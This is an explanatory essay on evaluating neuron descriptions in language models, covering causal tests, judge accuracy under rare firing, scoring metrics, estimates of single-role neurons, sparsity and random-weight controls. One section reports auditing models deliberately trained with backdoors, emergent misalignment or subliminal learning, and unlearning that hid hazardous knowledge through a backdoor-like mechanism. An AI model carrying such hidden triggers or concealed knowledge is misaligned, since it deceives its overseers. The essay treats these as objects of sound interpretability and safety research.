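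Testing the second claim requires an intervention. To test whether a neuron carries "Colorado", a researcher could record its activation while the model processes "Denver is in the state of", then run the model on "Salt Lake City is in the state of" with the neuron's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the label is right, "Colorado" should become a more likely output. This test is more specific than ablation, which shows that the model depends on the neuron but not what information the neuron provides.

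Huang and colleagues applied both tests to descriptions from the 2023 OpenAI project. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect described.

The causal half of that result is weaker evidence about the labels than it seems. Many neurons usually contribute to a single fact, so replacing one activation may leave the answer at "Utah" even if the label is right. A better test is to measure how much the probability of "Colorado" changes and compare this with the change from replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons. The prompt must also be one where the model would use the neuron, as the example of the hexadecimal color code feature showed. This kind of intervention doesn't measure how often the neuron fires on Colorado or on tornadoes.

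### Goodfire's results

The most ambitious tests of neuron descriptions so far come from Tigges and colleagues. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote short descriptions of them. A judge model then used the descriptions for three tasks:

- It told passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers ablated the neuron and put the simulated activations in its place, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
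- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These results are hard to reconcile with the reputation neurons in language models had for being impossible to describe. But each result supports a narrower claim than "the description gives the neuron's main role".

The 73% is probably the most informative figure, because it weights errors by how much they affect the model. A wrong prediction on a token where the neuron makes no difference doesn't lower it. But the 73% is a share of the damage that perfect predictions would undo, not of all the damage. If perfect predictions would undo only 80% of the total, for instance, the simulated activations would undo about 58% of it. The test also doesn't require knowing the neuron's effect, because the output vector stays in the model and produces that effect whenever the simulated activation is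 right.

Impressively, text written from a few lines of description produces stronger responses than the examples found by the traditional search. But the test favors whichever description leads to the strongest response. For the invented bridge unit, a writer given the description "dental bridges" would do better than one given "physical bridges".

### What 95% accuracy means for a rare event

Even if the judge is 95% accurate, in ordinary text the neuron could fire at a rate far from 95% when the judge expects it to.

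If a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 1,000, and a judge correctly identifies 95% of the passages in which it fires and 95% of those in which it doesn't, most of the firings the judge predicts are wrong. In a million passages, the neuron fires in 1,000, and the judge identifies 950 of them. The judge also wrongly predicts a firing in 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950. Only 950 of its 50,900 predicted firings, or 1.9%, are real.

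Statisticians call the first 95% sensitivity and the second specificity. They measure specificity on the passages where the neuron is silent, whereas the specificity reported for the Arabic script feature was measured on that feature's firings. If we trust the judge about which passages fit the description, its specificity in the terms used for that feature is 95% and its sensitivity is 1.9%. Almost every firing fits the description, but the description is far too broad, because the neuron fires in only about one of every 50 passages that fit it.

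The real figure could be much better or worse, because different kinds of judge reach the same accuracy. All four in this table score 95% on a test with equal numbers of firing and random passages:

| Firing passages recognized | Silent passages rejected | Correct predictions per million passages | False predictions per million passages | Share of predictions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
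| 100% | 90% | 1,000 | 99,900 | 1% |
| 95% | 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 91% | 99% | 910 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 90.1% | 99.9% | 901 | 999 | 47% |

How often the neuron fires matters just as much. If both rates were 95%, 16% of the predictions that the neuron fires would be correct for a neuron that fires in 1 passage out of 100, and 68% for one that fires in 1 out of 10. How often a neuron fires depends in turn on the cut-off for counting it as firing.

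Running the model shows exactly whether a neuron fires, so nobody needs a description for that. The calculation is useful because it shows how little a balanced test penalizes a vague description. A description that wrongly fits 5% of random text loses only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, because random text makes up half the test. If a study separately reported how often a description fits text that activates the neuron and how often it wrongly fits random text, along with how often the neuron fires, readers could calculate how often text that fits the description activates the neuron.

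### Testing the scores themselves

A good score should drop when a correct description is made worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 scores against this standard in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They started with units, the concept that best matches each unit, and a list of the inputs in which that concept is present. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of the list to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs to imitate a description that is too broad.

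Their simplest example is a neuron that fires on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every firing fits the description "animal", so its specificity is perfect, and a study that looked only at the pictures that activate the neuron would accept it. Its sensitivity is just 50%. The description "dog" has perfect sensitivity, because the neuron fires on both dogs, but covers only two of the three firings. Only "pet" does well on both. (Oikarinen and colleagues use different words. They treat the concept as a prediction of the firing, so they call specificity recall and sensitivity precision.)

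The table gives results for six of the scores, averaged over image and language models. The last column shows how reliably each score ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. It comes from a separate test on units whose role is already known, such as the neurons in a classifier's last layer.

| Score | Units whose score fell, missing labels | Units whose score fell, extra labels | Ranking of correct descriptions |
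|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity alone | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| F1, which combines the two | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Correlation is the best score when it is computed over inputs of every kind, but among the worse ones when half of the inputs are the unit's strongest examples and half are random. Most simulation studies use the second version. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 of the strongest examples and 25 random inputs. If a concept occurs in 1 input out of 1,000, doubling the list of inputs marked as containing it adds another 1 in 1,000. The chance that any of the 25 random inputs is among the additions is about 2.5%, so the score usually stays the same. With five random passages, as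 in the test by Choi and colleagues, the chance is 0.5%.

Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found fairly low F1 scores for descriptions that had done very well in simulation. They also conclude that scores based on newly written text fail the missing labels test, because the writer's prompts never cover everything the unit responds to.

The team got essentially the same results when it replaced the random additions, which only crudely imitate a vague description, with real broader categories. Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

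A score can also pass both tests and favor the wrong main role. Here are five descriptions of the invented bridge unit, assuming that each fits exactly the tokens in question and no others:

| Description | Share of the 16 strongest firings that fit | Correlation over all text | Share of the effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental bridges | 63% | 0.32 | 0% |
| Figurative bridges | 0% | 0.28 | 11% |
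| Physical bridges | 38% | 0.91 | 89% |
| Physical and dental bridges | 100% | 0.96 | 89% |
| All three | 100% | 0.63 | 100% |

Correlation over all text easily rules out "dental bridges", the single use that best fits the strongest firings. But it ranks "physical and dental bridges" above "physical bridges", even though the dental firings have no measured effect. That ranking correctly reflects what the unit responds to, but neither correlation nor any other score that compares descriptions only with activations can show which of those responses the model relies on.

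### Using neurons to do a job

Researchers can also test labels by seeing what people can do with them. Shone and Dunlap had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons in open models, based on the examples that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and what the J-lens showed about their outputs. They then used these neurons for practical tasks without further training.

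One task was detecting harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. The comparison with search is better evidence about the neurons' labels, because neither method used labeled examples. If the chosen neurons responded only to telltale words, they should have had little advantage over a keyword search.

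A neuron's label can be correct even if the neuron detects harmful text less accurately than a trained classifier. The classifier can learn from examples which combination of signals separates a request for a weapon from a scene in a thriller, while a neuron with the right main role may fire on both. Harmful text is rare in most settings, so even if a neuron's secondary uses make it fire only occasionally on harmless text, those firings can outnumber the correct ones.

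Steering tests the output side of a label, which detection does not. These neurons steered about as well as trained methods, which is a good result for vectors that nobody trained for steering. However, prompting and finetuning (further training on examples) are harder to beat than those methods, and ranked first and second on AxBench, the benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025).

The most demanding task was auditing, or looking for hidden behavior in a model. Shone and Dunlap used models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Some had a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a secret trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from training data with no visible connection to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. The team compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original to find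 those responsible for the new behavior. An auditor could use neurons to help identify the flaw.

Audits like this can be checked against a known answer, the planted backdoor. This is rare in interpretability, where there is no official list of neuron roles to check a label like "bridges" against. The method also relies on neurons keeping much the same functions after finetuning, as Shone and Dunlap found they do. If finetuning gave neurons new roles, descriptions from the original model would mislead the auditor.

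Researchers have also examined unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. On a set of cybersecurity questions, most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models' accuracy dropped, so a test based only on their answers would have counted this as forgetting, but the drop came from a mechanism that resembled a backdoor. Examining neurons helped the researchers understand how that mechanism worked.

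Success at these tasks is evidence about groups of neurons, and a few wrong labels would hardly affect it. An auditor can also recover from a wrong label by running another experiment. Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own, because they come from brief training and the original model is available for comparison.

These tasks only weakly test whether a neuron's other uses are secondary, and selective removal would test it better. A researcher could ablate the Colorado neuron, then measure how much the model's performance drops on texts about Colorado, on storm reports, and on a large sample of other texts. If the label describes the neuron's main role, most of the total drop should come from the texts about Colorado. A drop on the storm reports would reveal the tornado use, even if no description had mentioned it.

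## How many neurons have a single main role?

Researchers can run tests like these on thousands of neurons and report the share that pass. Published shares range from under 2% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026. Models and tools improved greatly in those three years, but the studies also counted different things.

### The 2023 figures

In "Towards Monosemanticity", a person rated neurons and SAE features from a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the unit represented. A high score meant that the rater had a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis that also explained the words the unit promotes. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

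That model had only 512 neurons. A network with so few neurons benefits more from using each one in several roles, so the result is weak evidence about models with a thousand times as many.

The other well-known figure comes from the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this was 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, and a neuron counted if its description explained more than half of the variance in its activations. This threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between real and simulated activations. Only 0.33% of the neurons reached 0.8, so a slightly stricter threshold would have cut the share to about a fifth of that 1.7%.

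Some of the other 98% probably had a main role that GPT-4 failed to describe. A year later, Choi and colleagues got an average correlation of 0.61 on a similar test of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly by choosing the best of many descriptions. Some of the improvement may be due to the different model rather than better tools.

### What the 90% counts

In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These categories add up to about 100%, which leaves almost no room for poles with two clear but unrelated jobs, which is what most people mean by polysemantic.

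Cammarata calls the audits behind these numbers preliminary. An earlier draft left out the overall figure, but reviewers wanted a reference point, so Cammarata restored it with a warning not to rely on it too heavily. The share of neurons with a single main role varies with the cut-off for weak activations, a neuron's depth in the network, how densely small circuits overlap there, and what counts as one thing.

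The invented bridge unit could fit two of the categories, depending on the measure. Judged by its effect on the loss, it has one main job, physical bridges, and a minor related use, figurative bridges. Judged by summed activation (800 for physical bridges and 600 for figurative ones), it has two related jobs. Someone who treats every kind of connection as one concept would say it has a single job by either measure.

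The estimate is also for poles, and each neuron has two, one for positive activation and one for negative. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how often two exceptions fall in the same neuron. Many of those neurons could still have unrelated jobs at their two poles, so the share of neurons with a single role could be much lower than 90%. It would be close to 90% only if the two poles usually do related work or if one of them usually does very little, as with the "John" neuron.

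For strong activations, Cammarata also reports that about 97% of the poles in the sets he examined more closely were "non-arbitrary mixtures". This standard is easier to meet because it allows a pole to have two related roles, or roles that look unrelated but developed from one another, as Cammarata's theory of recursive generalization predicts. The samples were also small. If 97 of 100 poles passed, the 95% confidence interval would be about 92% to 99%, which accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in judging the poles.

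A Chinese news report on the essay put 99% in its headline. That number probably comes from the last layer of Cammarata's retrained image model, where 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret.

These are the main estimates, with what each study counted:

| Year and model | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, one-layer language model | A rater's confidence in a hypothesis about a neuron, from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
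| 2023, GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose description explains over half of their variance | 1.7% |
| October 2026, Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| October 2026, smaller samples | Strong activations that do not form an arbitrary mixture | About 97% |
| November 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Neurons with one mode, or one mode that far outweighs the rest in causal importance | Most |
| November 2026, Llama and other open models | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

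The 1.7% and 90% figures conflict much less than they appear to, because a neuron can have one main role and still get a poor description, and even a correct description may predict its exact activations badly. For example, "fires on ships" could correctly describe a neuron's main role without predicting that it fires twice as strongly on "liner" as on "ferry".

The November results agree with Cammarata's estimate in direction but don't confirm the number. "Most" could mean 60%, and Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The 1% from Shone and Dunlap is a share of cases and covers only what a neuron writes.

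All these figures also count every neuron or pole equally, however much the model depends on it. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from older networks, singly and in groups, and found that easily interpretable neurons, such as those that respond only to cats, were no more important than confusing ones. If the same is true of Qwen3-32B, the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands account for about the same share of the model's work. But if each of those poles mattered ten times as much as a typical one, 3% of poles would account for 24% of the total.

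### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Goodfire's November study also tested whether a model can work without most of its neurons' activity. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the router activates a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Another group, the shared expert, is active for every token.

For each token and layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. The loss rose by 2.9%.

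For example, if the model's loss were 2.00, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%, which is a small change for removing so much activity.

An average over ordinary text can hide damage to particular abilities, though. Part of the study is about restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which occur when both of a gated neuron's dot products are negative. These activations tend to be small because SiLU barely dips below zero. If u·x = −3, the activation is at most about 0.8, so a rule that keeps the strongest activations will usually discard it. At least some weak activations therefore seem to matter for reasoning.

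The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert. As inneratom-ai points out, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule when the shared expert is included. A shared expert of 512 neurons would give that result, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together instead of protecting the shared expert, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. By this measure, the model is still sparse, but less so than the 92.2% suggests.

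### The same test on 23 models

inneratom-ai then ran the test the other way round, fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and counting the neurons that each model had to keep. The 23 open models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every neuron is available on every token.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

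| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Growth in neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

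In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million. The share that the model needs falls by less than half, far too little to offset that growth. The families differ partly because they cover different size ranges, but in every family the number of neurons kept grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

A falling share is good news for a researcher who wants to describe one neuron, because it suggests that the neuron is important on fewer tokens. The number of neurons matters more to an auditor who wants to account for a whole prediction, and 286,000 is far too many to read through. But few questions about a model require a complete account. The subject-verb agreement circuits that Arora and colleagues traced in Llama 3.1 8B needed only about 200 neurons.

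The same study produced the evidence that a router's sorting can make neurons look selective, meaning their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. Neurons in experts looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items, the neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked almost as selective on these groups as on the router's.

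Nobody has published this check for Goodfire's model. The objection can't apply to Cammarata's 90% estimate, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model with no router.

### Why a sparse network can still have neurons with several roles

Sparsity is about how many neurons matter on one token, so it doesn't show whether a neuron has a single role across many tokens. A neuron for commas would be active often and still have one role. If a neuron responded only to Arabic script, DNA sequences and cricket scores, it would have three roles even though it was silent on almost all text.

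The 7.8% in Goodfire's test is consistent with the second kind. If a neuron is among the strongest on 7.8% of the tokens that reach it, those tokens could belong to 78 unrelated topics that each make up 0.1% of the total.

The superposition hypothesis also predicts sparsity. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, packing unrelated concepts together helps when the concepts are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time. If most neurons in a network are inactive on most tokens, the neurons may have single roles, or the network may be one where packing works especially well. Goodfire's sparsity result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the company's case for single roles rests on the separate work on modes.

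The title *LLMs are not already clean* is therefore stronger than the evidence in part 1. inneratom-ai describes the study as a test of whether models are clean by the sparsity definition, and the rising number of neurons doesn't conflict with the claim that 90% of poles have one main job. Both could be true if language models develop more specialized neurons as they grow, because a larger model could then use more neurons on each token while each does something narrower. Cammarata's larger image models showed this kind of specialization, with separate neurons for specific kinds of car where the smaller ones had a single car neuron.

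Sparsity affects how useful a single-role estimate is. Describing only a neuron's strong activations is enough if the model barely needs the weak ones. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, so descriptions based on the top few percent of activations would leave out much of the activity it depends on. Weaker activations can also come from very different inputs, as Oikarinen and Weng found in an image model, so a figure like 97% for strong activations may not hold for the rest.

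### A control with random weights

Any high score for interpretability needs a comparison with something that should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made that comparison for SAE features. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

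- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread, in one version with the tokens' starting vectors also randomized and in another with those vectors left intact
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's starting vector, so that even the same word never looks the same twice

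A language model described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Only the version with fresh noise scored close to chance.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its features are easy to describe because it processes the same word in a similar way each time. If "coffee" always enters as the same vector, random layers will turn it into something fairly consistent, and an SAE can learn a feature that fires on "coffee". The description "the word 'coffee'" then gets an excellent score. Fresh noise destroys this consistency, which is probably why the scores drop sharply.

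Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …)

Here each p is one token's share of the feature's total activation on its strongest examples. This quantity, called entropy, is 0 for a feature that fires only on "coffee" and 3 for one that fires equally on eight different words. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as we would expect if later features represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The standard score did not show this difference between trained and random features.

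The problem was smaller in small models. The randomized version of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively poorly, and Bricken and colleagues had found that automated scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones well. Earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many of its concepts are rare and already tied to particular words, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

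They recommend that researchers routinely run the same measurements on a randomized model and measure how abstract the features are. Part of the case against neurons was that SAE features looked much better, but if features from an untrained network can also look good, a high score doesn't establish that the SAE has found the units the model computes with.

The neuron result also needs to be compared with a randomized network. Heap and colleagues studied SAE features, so their result is not direct evidence against the 90% figure. They would not be surprised to find polysemantic neurons in a random network, and trained neurons might have a single main job far more often than random ones. But if raters also found one main job in 60% of the poles in a randomized Qwen3-32B, the evidence for an effect of training would be the 30-point gap rather than the full 90%.

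Comparing neurons with random directions in the trained model tests whether neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. This control is separate from random weights, which test whether the roles come from training. Tigges and colleagues used random directions in their work on modes. There is good reason to use them for any estimate based on reading examples, because annotators studying BERT found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons.

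### Clean neurons and complicated circuits

Even if nearly every neuron had one main role, a model's behavior could still be hard to understand. Researchers who favor studying neurons provide the clearest evidence for this.

Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, had already shown that circuits of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. But they also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has "too many neurons" for a person to interpret easily. inneratom-ai dates their work to November 2025, a year before Goodfire's study, and Goodfire cites it as part of the research that its own study continues.

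To answer one question in the researchers' state-capital task, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to link Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Using tracing, the researchers found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score for the model's top answers. They picked out 23 of them with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' supposed roles.

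A single neuron from the group for saying a capital was enough to change the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is strong evidence that some neurons have a clear role and a large effect. But the account leaves out more than 230 of the 257 neurons, and the question takes only two steps of reasoning.

A circuit can have far more connections than neurons. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues ranked the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons and had to keep about 100,000 connections to reproduce a little over 80% of the model's preference. Correctly labeling all 1,000 neurons would not explain how those connections produce the answer. Partly for this reason, Transluce's later tool, *ADAG*, groups neurons into labeled clusters.

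In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson assume that neurons are polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context. They also argue that even a perfect set of units would not be enough to read a circuit from the weights. All units communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units, so their vectors have to overlap. Two units that never work together can therefore appear strongly connected. The weights would contain many such connections, some of them useless or even harmful to the model.

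This argument holds whether or not neurons are polysemantic. In Qwen3-8B, 442,368 neurons write to a residual stream with only a few thousand entries, so their output vectors would overlap even if each neuron had exactly one role.

Linsefors (2026) combines the two views in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that compressing both would create too much noise from overlapping signals. A network could use some of its neurons to correct the resulting errors, but Linsefors thinks this would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also points to a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. It produced fewer active components in the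 MLP blocks than there are neurons, which would be odd if each neuron held several components.

This position seems the most plausible of the three because it can explain both why single neurons now seem fairly easy to interpret and why circuits remain hard to interpret. It is still mostly a theoretical argument, and the count of components depends on how the method defines a component.

### Whether the result holds on unusual text

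An estimate based on ordinary text may not hold where people most need it. In November, testingthewaters praised Goodfire's work but argued that the value of interpretability lies in predicting what a model will do in new situations. One simple test would be whether people can predict the model's behavior better from an explanation in terms of neurons than from reading the prompt.

This test is demanding because anyone who reads a prompt asking for the capital of Texas can predict the answer without looking at any neurons. The answer is harder to predict from the prompt alone when the model has to learn a new pattern from it. For example, testingthewaters suggests inventing a random process with hidden states, showing the model a series of observations from it, and asking for the next one. Another suggestion is to use "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely.

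A neuron could behave differently on rare kinds of text without affecting the estimates much. Suppose it fires strongly on 10,000 tokens about ships in a large sample of ordinary text, and on five tokens in prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Any count would correctly give it one main role, but the other five firings might be the ones a safety researcher wants to know about.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond the models tested. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters, including the open model Kimi K3, but the sparsity figures in Goodfire's November study all come from one model. As testingthewaters points out, outsiders can't check whether the methods work on the leading labs' models, whose designs are not public.

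The highest estimates come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, though work from Transluce and from Shone and Dunlap already supports part of the case for neurons.

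The two sides have rarely responded to each other directly so far. inneratom-ai invited criticism, especially from Goodfire, but neither inneratom-ai's post nor the one by testingthewaters received any comments on LessWrong in its first days. inneratom-ai also promised a labeling study to test the 90% estimate. The study would be most useful if it drew poles at random, reported results at several cut-offs, and mixed in random directions without telling the raters which ones were random.
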